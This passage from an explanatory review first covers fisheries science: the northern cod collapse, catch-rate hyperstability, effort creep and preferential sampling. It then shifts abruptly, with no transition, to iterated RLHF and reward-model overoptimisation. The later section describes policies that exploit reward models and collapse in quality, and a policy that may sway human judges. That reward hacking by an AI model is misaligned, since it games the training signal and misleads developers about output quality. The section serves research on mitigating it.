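Myers and Cadigan tested this idea. When they assumed that the survey's errors were independent across age groups, the data seemed to support a large rise in natural mortality. But the same model implied that the stock in 1991 had been three times as large as in the mid-1980s, which they considered completely unrealistic. A survey that overestimates three-year-olds usually overestimates four-year-olds too, because the same crew and net sampled both. When they allowed for such shared errors, the model fit far better and the rise in natural mortality was no longer significant.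 Fishing mortality for older fish was above 1 in 1989 and 1990, so boats caught more than half of them each year. Rose and colleagues put the sustainable share for this stock at about 10%.

With data from 1993, the model estimated higher natural mortality from 1991 onwards. Myers and Cadigan distrusted that result because the 1993 catch data were poor and the model's errors still had a strange pattern. Their test is good evidence against one catastrophic winter, but less conclusive about a longer period of higher mortality.

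Rose and colleagues argued that many cod had moved south. Research catch rates in the corridor quadrupled in 1990, but cod should not have become more abundant in the south if boats had simply emptied the north first. Fish caught off southeastern Newfoundland also began to resemble northern ones. Cod make natural antifreeze in winter, and only 3 of 218 fish tested in March and April before the winter of 1991–1992 had reached a certain high level, compared with 40 of 67 from 1992 to 1995. Cold water in the holding tanks cannot easily explain this change, because the two coldest winters in the tanks came before it.

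The team also found that young cod at the southern edge had more vertebrae than earlier fish from the area, a trait typical of northern cod. This evidence is weaker, because cold water early in life can also raise the number of vertebrae, and these fish hatched in 1990, during an exceptionally cold period.

The cause of such a move is uncertain. *Recent changes in the winter distribution and movements of northern Atlantic cod* (1995) found that cod had concentrated farther south and spread into deeper water during unusually cold years, but could not establish a direct link with the environment. American plaice, a flatfish fished only lightly in the north, changed in much the same way as cod, so something other than fishing was probably affecting the area.

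Lilly and colleagues judged that fishing was ultimately the main cause and that changes in the cod's distribution and weight contributed. They also suspected that misreported catches explained much of the mismatch between catches and surveys, which makes the other causes hard to separate. The dispute matters less for catch rates, because both sides describe a stock that was shrinking while boats could still find dense groups of fish. Rose and colleagues thought the move brought the cod within easier reach of the boats, and they did not consider it an alternative to overfishing.

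### Bass and parrotfish

Catch rates from sport fishing can be even more misleading. Erisman, Allen and colleagues (2011), in *The illusion of plenty*, studied kelp bass and barred sand bass in southern California, where people have fished them only for sport since 1953. About 80% of the yearly catch of each species came during its spawning months, when the fish gather.

As an independent measure, the researchers had 1,086 surveys from 1980 to 2008 in which biologists recorded the fish drawn in with cooling water at three coastal power stations. They also had divers' counts of kelp bass at two reefs. The biomass of both species in the power station surveys fell by 90% or more, and the divers' counts of kelp bass fell by 79%.

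When the researchers combined the three measures, β was 0.46 for kelp bass. For barred sand bass, they found no correlation between catch rate and abundance. Anglers' catch rates stayed fairly constant until 2003 and then collapsed. Assessments in the 1990s had judged both fisheries sustainable. In 1999, the charter boats alone landed over 2 million barred sand bass.

The way the fish spawn may explain the difference. Barred sand bass gather to spawn by the tens or hundreds of thousands at six main sites, which boats could visit every summer until those sites were nearly empty. Kelp bass spawn in smaller groups on reefs all along the coast, so anglers fished out one site after another and the overall catch rate declined gradually.

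The evidence is stronger for kelp bass, because its three independent measures agreed. For barred sand bass, the only independent measure came from the power stations, and most of the fish they caught were slightly too small to breed. A warmer climate regime since the late 1970s probably contributed to both declines, but it doesn't explain why the catch rates didn't reflect them.

In the Solomon Islands, *Hyperstability masks declines in bumphead parrotfish (Bolbometopon muricatum) populations* (2016) compared nine zones of one fishing ground, each with a different history of fishing, instead of comparing years. These large fish feed and sleep in groups on shallow reefs, often at sites that local people know. Over 21 months, the researchers compared divers' counts of the fish with spearfishers' catch rates. Catch rates held up even where abundance approached zero. Factors other than fishing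 could explain the differences between zones, but catch rates failed to track abundance whatever the cause.

### Experiments in lakes

In *Experimental demonstration of catch hyperstability from habitat aggregation, not effort sorting*, Dassow, Ross and colleagues (2020) removed most of the largemouth bass from one basin of Camp Lake in Wisconsin to see what happened to catch rates, which nobody can do in an ocean. Over 11 weeks, they reduced the number of bass from 352 to 25, moving most of the fish to the lake's other basin. They estimated how many were left by tagging and recapturing them.

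Each week, three anglers drawn at random from a fixed group of seven fished the basin. This ruled out effort sorting, since no one could quit when fishing became poor. The anglers also fished a nearby lake that the team left alone, where catch rates stayed high all summer, so the season does not explain the results.

β was 0.47. As the number of bass fell from about 350 to 75, the average catch fell from about 4 to 1.5 fish per hour, a drop of 63% for a loss of 79%. The catches were spread evenly along the shore, so the anglers were not exploiting a few special spots. Dassow and colleagues suggest that bass from open water moved into the shallows as others disappeared. Anglers fish the shallows because bass prefer them, and this ordinary habit was apparently enough to cause hyperstability.

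Effort sorting can also be enough to keep catch rates high as fish decline. Dassow and colleagues describe a 2013 study of rainbow trout in British Columbia by Ward, Askey and Post. In lakes open to everyone, catch rates were hyperstable, and the anglers at lakes with few trout were more experienced. Catch rates were not hyperstable in a set of experimental lakes that a single angler fished.

Mosley, Dassow and colleagues (2022), in *Species differences, but not habitat, influence catch rate hyperstability*, looked for the same pattern in 210 Wisconsin lakes. They compared angler interviews with surveys in which biologists stunned fish with an electric current and counted them. Catch rates were hyperstable for all six species, though to very different degrees.

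| Species | β | Implied catch rate when 10% of the fish are left |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow perch | 0.06 | 86% |
| Black crappie | 0.22 | 61% |
| Bluegill | 0.25 | 56% |
| Smallmouth bass | 0.28 | 53% |
| Largemouth bass | 0.44 | 36% |
| Walleye | 0.76 | 17% |

The estimate for largemouth bass, which comes from comparing many lakes, is close to the experimental one, which comes from emptying a single basin. The estimate for yellow perch is less certain. Mosley and colleagues corrected for survey error, but they assumed the same amount of error for every species and had checked the electric surveys against tagging only for walleye and largemouth bass. Perch often live in deeper water than the surveys covered, away from shore. If the surveys measured perch less precisely than the team assumed, the true β is higher than 0.06.

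For walleye, the bias is probably in the other direction, because the electric surveys were also hyperstable. Their catch varied roughly as abundance to the power 0.66 when density was measured by lake area, or 0.78 when it was measured by length of shore. If anglers' catch rates vary as the survey's catch to the power 0.76, they vary as true abundance to the power 0.76 × 0.66 = 0.50 or 0.76 × 0.78 = 0.59. Other studies of walleye anglers in northern Wisconsin, listed by Dassow and colleagues, found 0.83 in 2005 and 0.53 in 2018. With 10% of the walleye left, catch rates would be 15% of their original level under the first value and 30% under the second. Even for one well-studied species in one region, then, managers can't just look up β and correct the catch rate.

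## How do fishers' choices of place, gear and target distort catch records?

Skippers choose where, when and with what gear to fish, usually to catch one species, and catch records reflect those choices. *Effort-driven bias* is the error these choices cause in an index of abundance. Opinion polls have a similar problem when people choose whether to answer, and statisticians can analyse both with the same formula.

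### Boats that leave emptied cells

In a hypothetical fishing ground, five cells each start with enough fish for a catch rate of 10 tonnes per hour. The fleet fishes a different cell each year, and its catch rate there falls steadily from 10 to 2, for an average of 6. Fish do not move between cells, and fished cells do not recover. The table shows the average catch rate a boat would get in each cell, and bold marks the cell the fleet fished.

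| Year | A | B | C | D | E | Average over fished cells | Average over all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **6** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 2 | **6** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | **6** | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **6** | 10 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **6** | 6 | 2.8 |

Managers see only the bold numbers. The recorded catch rate stays at 6 for five years while the average over all cells falls by 70%. In the sixth year no cell yields more than 2, so the recorded catch rate drops by two thirds.

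New Zealand's abalone, or pāua, live in many separate populations, which makes this kind of error likely. Neubauer (2017) warns in *Spatial bias in pāua Haliotis iris catch-per-unit-effort* that fishing such populations can stop catch rates from tracking the size of the stock. Pāua assessments still relied on catch rates at the time.

Walters (2003), in *Folly and fantasy in the analysis of spatial catch rate data*, points out that calculating any index for a whole fishing ground amounts to filling in a table like this one. Averaging only the fished cells gives the same result as filling every gap with that year's average. Walters prefers to fill the years before a cell was fished with its first catch rates, and the years after with its last. In the example, using the opening rate of 10 and the closing rate of 2 restores the true averages exactly. This works because the cells were stable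 before the boats came and did not recover after they left, conditions that can't be assumed in a real fishery.

When a stock shrinks into fewer cells and the boats follow it, Walters suggests filling the abandoned cells with zeros instead, since boats would presumably still go there if there were fish. Zeros would be wrong in the example above, where each abandoned cell keeps a fifth of its fish. Analysts therefore need to know why the boats left, and they may not be able to learn this from catch records alone.

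### Why more records do not remove the bias

Statisticians call sampling *preferential* when the choice of locations depends on the values being measured. Diggle, Menezes and Su (2008), in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, simulated its effects on maps with an average value of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. They took 100 measurements per map and used a standard method to predict the value at the centre. When each one-unit increase in value made a location about seven times as likely to be sampled, the predictions were too high by 1.3 to 1.6 on average.

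The bias was close to zero when locations were random. It was also small when measurements were clustered in places unrelated to the values on the map, although the predictions were less precise. Boats that crowd near a port therefore need not bias the average, provided that fish are no denser there than elsewhere. However, in the simulations of *Confronting preferential sampling when analysing population distributions*, even moderate preferential sampling could bias estimates of animal density by 40%.

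Suppose half the cells in a fishing ground yield 1 tonne per hour and half yield 3, so the true average is 2. If boats are three times as likely to choose a rich cell, their records average 2.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.33 to 2.67 with 100 records and from 2.48 to 2.52 with 10,000. The extra records narrow the interval around the wrong number, so the error of 0.5 grows from about 6 standard errors to about 58. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same result for opinion polls, where the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size if the sampled share of the population and the strength of the selection stay constant.

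A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reviews, shows how little selection it takes to ruin a large sample:

error of the sample average = correlation × √((N − n)/n) × standard deviation

Here N is the number of places that boats could sample and n is the number they do sample. The correlation is between whether a place is sampled and how many fish it holds. If boats sample 10,000 of a million places with a correlation of 0.05, the error is about half a standard deviation. A random sample of four places would typically have an error about as large. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) calls the size of this equivalent random sample the *effective sample size*. If the 10,000 places were chosen at random, the correlation would typically be about 0.001 and the error would be 50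 times smaller.

Returning to the same 10,000 places adds records but changes nothing in the formula. User ratings have the same weakness when dissatisfied users don't leave ratings.

A constant bias distorts a trend less than it distorts an estimate of how many fish there are. In the example with rich and poor cells, the average from the boats' catches is 25% too high. If every cell lost half its fish and fishers kept the same preferences, that average would fall from 2.5 to 1.25, and managers would correctly conclude that half the fish were gone.

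Ducharme-Barth, Grüss and colleagues (2022), in *Impacts of fisheries-dependent spatial sampling patterns on catch-per-unit-effort standardization*, tested how the choice of fishing location affects abundance estimates by simulating 30 years of skipjack tuna fishing in the western Pacific. Each simulated dataset had 60,000 records, and a statistical model estimated abundance in unfished areas. When boats had a steady, mild preference for areas with more fish, the estimated trend was about as accurate as with random sampling. When the fleet's range grew from 1,000 to 10,000 km from Japan, or shrank by the same amount, the estimated trend tended to understate changes in abundance.

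The number of records was the same in every case, so the difference came from where the boats fished. Shrinking the fished area distorted the trend little until boats covered less than about 20–40% of a region. Very strong preferences also distorted the trend, because almost all the fishing then took place in the core of the stock's range.

### Boats that catch more every year

Better boats and equipment can keep a catch rate steady while fish numbers fall, even if fishers never change where they fish. Fisheries scientists call this gradual, unmeasured rise in fishing power *effort creep*. If catchability grows by 3% a year, after 20 years it is 1.03²⁰, or about 1.81, times as high. A flat catch rate then means that abundance has fallen to 1/1.81, or about 55%, of its original level.

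Effort creep, unlike hyperstability, can happen when the number of fish is constant. The two can also occur together. If the catch rate follows the power curve with β at 0.7 and catchability rises by 3% a year, a catch rate that stays flat over 20 years means the number of fish has fallen by 57%.

Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, describes many sources of rising fishing power. By one estimate, better radio communication doubled the fishing power of Japanese purse seiners (boats that surround schools of fish with a net) during the 1950s. In an Australian prawn fishery, satellite positioning without a plotter raised a trawler's fishing power by 4%. With a plotter, the gain was 7% in the first year and 12% by the third, as crews learned to use it. Trends in catch rates also depend on the unit of effort. If boats start setting their nets more often each day, the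 catch per day rises even if the catch per set does not.

In a 2019 review, Palomares and Pauly collected 51 estimates of effort creep, most of them between 2% and 4% a year. According to SeafoodSource, a trade publication, the average was 2%, which would double a fleet's fishing power in 35 years. The review also found that longer studies gave lower estimates:

annual creep in per cent = 13.8 × (length of study in years)^−0.511

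This gives about 4.3% for a 10-year study, 3.0% for 20 years and 1.3% for a century. Palomares and Pauly suggest that researchers often publish short studies to correct for an effective new technology, which would make estimates from short studies unusually high. Hoyle adds that estimates from long studies can be too low, because such studies tend to miss equipment added to existing boats and the knowledge crews accumulate.

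The table compares this review's findings with other estimates that Hoyle reports. The last column shows the loss of fish that a flat catch rate would hide after 20 years of creep.

| Fishery | Annual creep | Hidden decline |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese tuna longliners in the Pacific, counting only the replacement of boats | 0.2–2.2% | 4–35% |
| Most estimates in the 2019 review | 2–4% | 33–54% |
| Four purse seine fleets in the western and central Pacific, 1993–2010 | 3.8% | 53% |
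| Purse seiners in the waters of several Pacific island countries, 2006–2018 | 3–6% | 45–69% |
| All fisheries during the 20th century | 5% | 62% |

The figures measure different things. The first omits improvements to boats that stayed in the fleet, while the last includes gains from replacing whole fishing methods with more efficient ones. A manager therefore can't simply apply the average to a particular fleet, but Hoyle thinks it is rarely plausible to assume no creep at all. In a 2022 assessment of Indian Ocean bigeye tuna, adding creep of only 1% a year lowered the estimated stock from 27% to 17% of its unfished level.

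### Boats that change their target

A change of target can make one species seem to disappear and hide the decline of another. In the early 1960s, Japanese longliners, which trail lines with thousands of baited hooks, switched from albacore and yellowfin tuna for canning to bigeye and yellowfin for sashimi. Their catch rate for South Pacific albacore fell by about 90%. Taiwanese longliners, which kept targeting albacore, recorded a fall of about 50% over 40 years. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the switch, because the Taiwanese records began about a decade later and missed the early years of industrial fishing.

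The switch to bigeye also changed the gear. Bigeye swim deeper, so in the early 1970s Japanese crews began setting their hooks deeper. Hoyle cites an estimate that deeper hooks raised the catchability of bigeye by 39% between 1950 and 1990 but hardly affected that of yellowfin. Changes in bait may have biased the two species' records in opposite directions, by doubling the catchability of bigeye and halving that of yellowfin. If so, a steady catch rate for bigeye would mean that half the fish were gone, while the catch rate for yellowfin would halve even if their numbers hadn't changed. These estimates are very uncertain.

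Misreporting distorts the record after the fish are aboard. If boats always report 80% of their catch, the recorded catch rate is too low but its trend is still accurate. If a stricter quota leads them to hide more of their catch, the recorded rate falls even when the stock is stable.

Overreporting can hide a decline. In *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends* (2001), Watson and Pauly found that China had reported implausibly large catches in the 1990s, when officials had an incentive to show rising output. The inflated figures made the world's total catch appear to grow when it was probably shrinking. These figures were total catches rather than catch rates, but scientists use both to estimate the size of a stock.

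### When catch rates exaggerate a decline

Suppose the fleet in the five-cell example stays in cell A instead of moving on. Its catch rate falls from 10 to 2, or by 80%, while the average over all cells falls only from 10 to 8.4, or by 16%. This is called hyperdepletion. It can easily happen early in a fishery's history, when boats deplete familiar waters before they risk travelling farther.

Fish can also become harder to catch. Some learn to avoid hooks, and boats remove the boldest and most active fish first, so those that remain are warier on average. Catch rates may then fall steeply in the first years of fishing even if most of the fish survive.

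These effects became central to a dispute about the world's large predatory fish. Myers and Worm (2003), in *Rapid worldwide depletion of predatory fish communities*, estimated that industrial fishing typically removed 80% of their biomass within 15 years and eventually left only about 10%. They used research trawl surveys for four areas of continental shelf and Japanese longline catch rates for nine ocean regions. To each series they fitted a curve that falls towards a floor:

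share left after t years = (1 − δ) × e^(−rt) + δ

The rate of decline, r, averaged 0.16 per year and the floor, δ, averaged 0.10. With these values, 18% of the fish remain after 15 years. In the ocean regions, catch rates fell from 6–12 fish per 100 hooks to 0.5–2 during the first ten years of fishing. Myers and Worm considered their estimates conservative, partly because boats had become more efficient and partly because hooks fill up when fish are plentiful.

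Hampton, Sibert and Kleiber responded within two weeks in *Comments on Myers & Worm* (2003), and a longer exchange followed in 2005. Tuna scientists argued that the early catches were too small to have caused such steep declines. Yellowfin catch rates in the Pacific had dropped before 1970, when total catches were less than a tenth of their later level. If those early catches had removed most of the fish, the survivors could hardly have supported catches ten times as large.

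Myers and Worm answered that the first boats had removed an accumulated stock of large, old fish, and that the remaining fish then became more productive because there were fewer predators. They also cited surveys showing an 89% decline in the biomass of large open-ocean fish in the tropical Pacific. Their explanation could account for catches rising while catch rates fell, but only if productivity increased greatly.

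### Averaging over places and species

Walters objected to how Myers and Worm calculated catch rates. For each region and year, they divided total catch by total effort, which gives heavily fished cells more weight. If boats spend 90 hours in a cell that yields 2 tonnes per hour and 10 hours in one that yields 10, this method gives 2.8 tonnes per hour, although the average of the two cells is 6.

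Myers and Worm had checked this by averaging over map squares instead, and the results barely changed. But Walters pointed out that this average still omits the squares no boat has reached. When he filled those gaps with each square's first and last catch rates, his estimates still showed the stocks declining, but less severely. But tuna migrate, so if fishing elsewhere had already thinned out the fish in a square before the first boats arrived, its first catch rate would be too low and his estimates would understate the decline.

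Another objection was that Myers and Worm had added up catches of different species. Kleiber and Maunder (2008), in *Inherent bias in using aggregate CPUE to characterize abundance of fish species*, proved that such a total exaggerates the initial decline even when every species' own catch rate is accurate. This happens because easily caught species make up a larger share of the catch than of the stock, and they also decline fastest.

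Let qᵢ be the catchability of species i, Kᵢ its original abundance and E the fishing effort. When fishing begins, the two rates of decline are

decline in total abundance = E × ΣqᵢKᵢ / ΣKᵢ

decline in total catch rate = E × Σqᵢ²Kᵢ / ΣqᵢKᵢ

The total catch rate declines faster than total abundance unless all the species have the same catchability. Suppose a sea contains 100 fish of each of two species, and one unit of effort catches 40% of the first per year and 10% of the second. At the start, total abundance declines at 25% a year and the total catch rate at 34%. If fishing eventually removes 90% of the first species and 10% of the second, half of the fish remain, but the catch rate has fallen by 74%.

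The bias can reverse later if the easily caught species also reproduces much faster. Kleiber and Maunder consider this unlikely, since boats often target large fish, which tend to reproduce slowly. Their proof assumes that fishing drives the changes, that catchability is constant and that the stocks were stable beforehand. It shows the direction of the early error under those conditions, but not its size in the Japanese data.

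Tuna scientists have come to doubt the original reading of the longline data. Hoyle (2024) reports that they consider the declines of the 1950s too large to reflect lost biomass, given the small catches, and suggests that wariness and the early removal of easily caught fish may have contributed. That doesn't mean large fish are still plentiful, as the estimates of 17–27% for Indian Ocean bigeye show. The objections to longline catch rates mostly don't apply to the continental shelf results, which came from research surveys. In the Gulf of Thailand, for example, large fish declined by 60% during the first five years of industrial trawling. The open ocean has no continuous independent survey going back to the 1950s, so scientists cannot measure exactly how much the early catch rates exaggerated the losses.

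## Does retraining on the policy's latest answers repair the reward model?

AI developers can ask judges to label the policy's latest answers at any time. Iterated RLHF uses these labels to retrain the reward model after each round of policy training. In controlled experiments, this makes the reward model much harder to exploit but does not eliminate overoptimisation.

### From one batch of labels to many

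In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents on Atari games and simulated control tasks. In one test, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The situations an agent encountered changed as it learned, so the early comparisons did not cover its later behavior. The reward predictor captured only part of the true reward, and the agents sometimes acted bizarrely. In Pong, an agent could learn to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies.

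Developers of language models had a similar problem. According to Wolf and colleagues, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic adopted iterated RLHF in 2022 because their reward models had seen too few high-quality answers to score them reliably. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) list Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 among later examples of this approach. But commercial projects change many things between versions, so the effect of fresh labels is hard to isolate.

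### Four rounds with a fixed judge

Wolf and colleagues isolated that effect with small models. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their standard reward model had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds and compared several ways of carrying work over from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
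|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling was best, and sampling slightly beat using only the newest round |
| Reward model | Newest model, average of all models' scores, or average of their parameters | Little difference with the small reward models |
| Policy's starting point | Original policy, latest policy, or a blend | The original policy was the most robust |

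After one round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive at those distances regardless of how the team combined the data. Pooling the data had the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats.

The gap between the reward model's average score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration. The score distributions of the reward model and the gold model also still diverged when the policy had changed a lot, which comparing averages does not show.

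By the fourth round, the reward model trained on pooled labels had four times as many labels as the others, which may explain most of its lead. But a reward model trained only on the newest round had no more labels than the first reward model and still prevented the collapse, so the source of the answers also mattered.

With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores of the models from all rounds worked nearly as well as pooling, as did using the lowest score. Both methods need every old reward model during policy training, whereas pooling needs only one but makes each retraining longer.

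### Why old labels still help

A correct judgment about two answers stays correct after the policy stops writing answers like them. It becomes relevant again if developers restart the policy from its original version, which writes those kinds of answers.

In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, judges liked medium answers best, but the reward model could only favour longer answers or shorter ones. It learned to favour longer answers from the starting policy's pairs and shorter ones from the trained policy's pairs. If developers keep only the newer pairs and restart from the original policy with the same KL penalty (β = 0.23), the share of short answers rises from 45% to 81%, and only 18% are medium. The true reward falls from 0.45 to 0.18, even though every new label was accurate.

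If developers instead pool equal numbers of pairs from both policies, the two errors cancel and length doesn't affect the reward model's scores. That prevents the damage but doesn't improve the policy. A reward model that could score each length separately could fit the old and new answers together, so pooling helps most when the reward model is that flexible.

Old labels might be even more valuable with human judges, because a policy can sway people but not the gold model. In later rounds, human judges would see answers from a policy trained longer to please them, so their labels could be less reliable. Pooling would keep the earlier labels, but it would also keep every label from a judge the policy had misled. The reward model's scores could then agree better with the judges' verdicts in each round while the true quality of the answers fell.

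### Why restarting protects the policy

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies that continued training from the previous round's policy overoptimised in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that used the same method of sampling data but restarted each round improved every time. Restarting seems less efficient, however, because it discards the previous round's policy training.

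The team attributed the failure to a loss of variety, since a policy that almost always writes the same kind of answer rarely produces a better one to reinforce. They also tried blending the parameters from the start and end of the previous round. This steadily improved results on average, but the most overoptimised runs did not recover.

The KL penalty is another reason for caution. If each round penalises only the distance from the previous round's policy, the effects multiply. In the example from the first section, answer A scored one point more than answer B, and a penalty of β = 0.5 led the best policy to write A 88% of the time. After four rounds with a moving reference, that policy would write A 99.97% of the time, as if β had been 0.125 in a single round. This would happen even with a perfect reward model. In general,

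probability after K rounds ∝ original probability × exp(K × score / β)

Kim and colleagues tested this prediction with REBEL, a method that trains the policy to match differences in reward and measures its changes from the latest policy. Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, rose from 40.8% after one round of training to 43.8% after three, then fell to 42.9% after five, a small decline in the predicted direction. A modified version of REBEL, which subtracts some of the reward that the policy has already learned, reached 44.1% in the fifth round.

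A moving reference can still help for a few rounds by letting the policy move further from its starting point, as it did in the importance-weighting experiments, but the risk grows with the number of rounds.

### How on-policy data improve coverage

Kim and colleagues also offer a theory of why labels on the latest policy's answers can be much more informative. They analyse direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same kind of comparisons as a reward model. The aim is to find the target policy, the best policy under the KL penalty if the reward is exactly what judges want.

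Their measure of coverage, C, compares how much answers vary under the target policy and under the policy that supplies the pairs. C is the smallest number such that, for every combination of features, the variance under the target policy is at most C times the variance under the supplying policy. A high C means that the supplied pairs seldom differ in ways that matter for the target.

Let r be the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's. After training on n new pairs, the squared distance is at most

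constant × C(r) / n

where C(r) is the worst coverage of any policy within distance r. It is never more than exp(2r). As the policy gets closer to the target, C falls, and the next batch of the same size is more informative.

The table applies this formula to a policy that starts at a distance of 4. It assumes the worst case, C = exp(2r), and batches large enough to leave a squared distance of C/1,000.

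| Round | Distance before | C | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,981 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 32 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 1.1 | 0.033 |

If all four batches came from the starting policy, C would remain 2,981 and the final distance would be 0.86. Reaching 0.033 would take about 2,760 such batches. The gains from fresh data flatten once C is close to 1, because coverage can't improve further. Wolf and colleagues saw a similar flattening, though here the round in which it happens depends on the numbers chosen.

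Ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors, the labels needed to come within a distance ε of the target are

fixed data: C / ε²

on-policy data: max(C, R² / ε²) × log(R / ε)

where R limits how far the target can be from the starting policy, and C is the coverage at that distance. The first line is a worst case that no method using only the starting policy's pairs can avoid.

Under the theory, fresh data may not help if the first batch is too small to move the policy closer to the target. With batches a tenth as large, the formula would allow a distance of 5.5 after the first round, which is further from the target than the policy was at the start. On-policy training therefore still requires enough initial data to find good answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

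The target policy's answers must also vary in every feature, and the number of labels needed grows as the smallest variance shrinks. If the target policy writes one type of answer 99.99% of the time instead of 99%, retraining needs about 100 times as many labels.

Finally, the proof assumes that the model can represent the target policy and that judges report their true preferences. If the judges are wrong, training converges on what they reward, and better coverage would bring the policy to that wrong target sooner.

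Kim and colleagues tested on-policy training on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. A policy trained for five rounds kept improving, while one trained for five passes over the first round's data soon stopped improving and then got worse. With Llama 3 8B Instruct as a chatbot, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three passes over fixed data.

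The results fit the theory, but in the summarisation test the on-policy version had five times as many labels. The test shows that collecting new labels works better than reusing old ones, but not how much of the benefit comes from using the latest policy's answers.

The team also proposed taking half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of answers chosen to vary in every feature. In theory, this method needs only two rounds and works even if the starting policy has poor coverage. However, the fixed set currently has to be computed separately for every prompt, and the team tested only other methods in its language model experiments.

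### Collecting new labels throughout training

In iterated RLHF, the reward model still falls behind the policy during each round. Several methods from 2026 reduce this lag by updating both models together. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. They simulated human judges with a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

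They compared four ways of spending up to 200,000 labels:

| Method | Source of the answers | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | One reward model, then one policy |
| Periodic | Latest policy | Retrain on pooled data and restart the policy after every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Latest policy | Adjust both models after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Latest policy, with pairs chosen to be informative | Adjust both models after every 64 labels |

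All three methods that used fresh answers did much better than the offline one with the same number of labels. The clearest comparison is between offline and periodic training, which differ in little besides the freshness of the answers. It provides evidence, missing from the summarisation test, that labels are more useful when the latest policy wrote the answers.

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method's result with 200,000. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and the judge received the pair on which 100 small reward predictors disagreed most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

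Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, despite frequent updates. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which slightly reinforces each answer used for training, whether it wins or loses.

They also projected that a million labels would be worth a billion offline ones, but this extends the fitted curves well beyond their data. The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so exploiting a flaw in the simulator would have counted as an improvement. The experiment is strong evidence about which pairs to label, but it did not test whether people's judgments would stay reliable as the policy improved.

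### Updating without new judgements

Developers can also adapt a reward model to the policy's latest answers without asking anyone to judge them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a reward model that scores written critiques. In each training iteration, the method recalibrates this model on part of the data, then uses it to score critiques for the rest.

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) used existing preferences between real videos to train a video generator. With a fixed reward model, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a score for the amount of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28. CORE therefore keeps retraining the reward model on the generator's latest videos and on pairs of better and worse real videos. The training objective treats each new video as worse than a preferred real video, without anyone judging the new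 one.

This retraining was not enough on its own. In one run, the motion score fell from 84 to 17 between steps 350 and 450, and a lower learning rate only delayed the collapse. The full method also changed the generator's objective. It gave a video no extra reward for scoring higher than a real one, and it kept the features of generated videos close to those of real videos. With these changes, the motion score was 87 at step 600, but a measure of image quality fell from 68 before training to 64.

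*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, a method for language models that uses no outside labels during these updates. The reward model learns to predict its own average score for the policy's answers to each prompt. SAVE then treats answers that score well above this average as good and those well below it as bad, and trains the reward model to push their scores further apart.

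SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six tests from 76.0% to 77.3% with a 4-billion-parameter policy. More training on a fixed preference dataset gave 76.4%. When the team stopped updating the policy, accuracy reached only 76.5%, so answers from a changing policy seem to have helped.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the labels were designed. Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers gave 76.1%, and replacing the predicted average with the actual average of each group reduced accuracy to 68.6%. With another language model as the judge, a policy trained against the improved reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2%, compared with 51.7% for one trained against the original.

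Training a reward model on its own labels, like other forms of self-grading, can't reveal mistakes the model makes consistently, and may reinforce them. The modest gains probably come from making the reward model more consistent where it was already usually right.

### Penalising exploits as they appear

Instead of retraining the reward model, developers can add penalties for the habits it wrongly rewards. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tested this on clinical counselling and creative writing in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026). The counselling reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores and looked for bad habits in the high-scoring ones. It could add one penalty at a time, such as one for asking several questions at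 once. A smaller model checked every answer against the current list of penalties, and each match lowered the answer's reward by half a point.

The team measured true quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which language models play patients and grade the conversations from 1 to 6.

| Training | Best score | Average over steps 150–200 | Average reward model score over the same steps |
|---|---|---|---|
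| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

When the reward model was used alone, its score kept rising while the quality of the counselling declined. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, benchmark scores also fell, and almost every story came to include the word "galactic".

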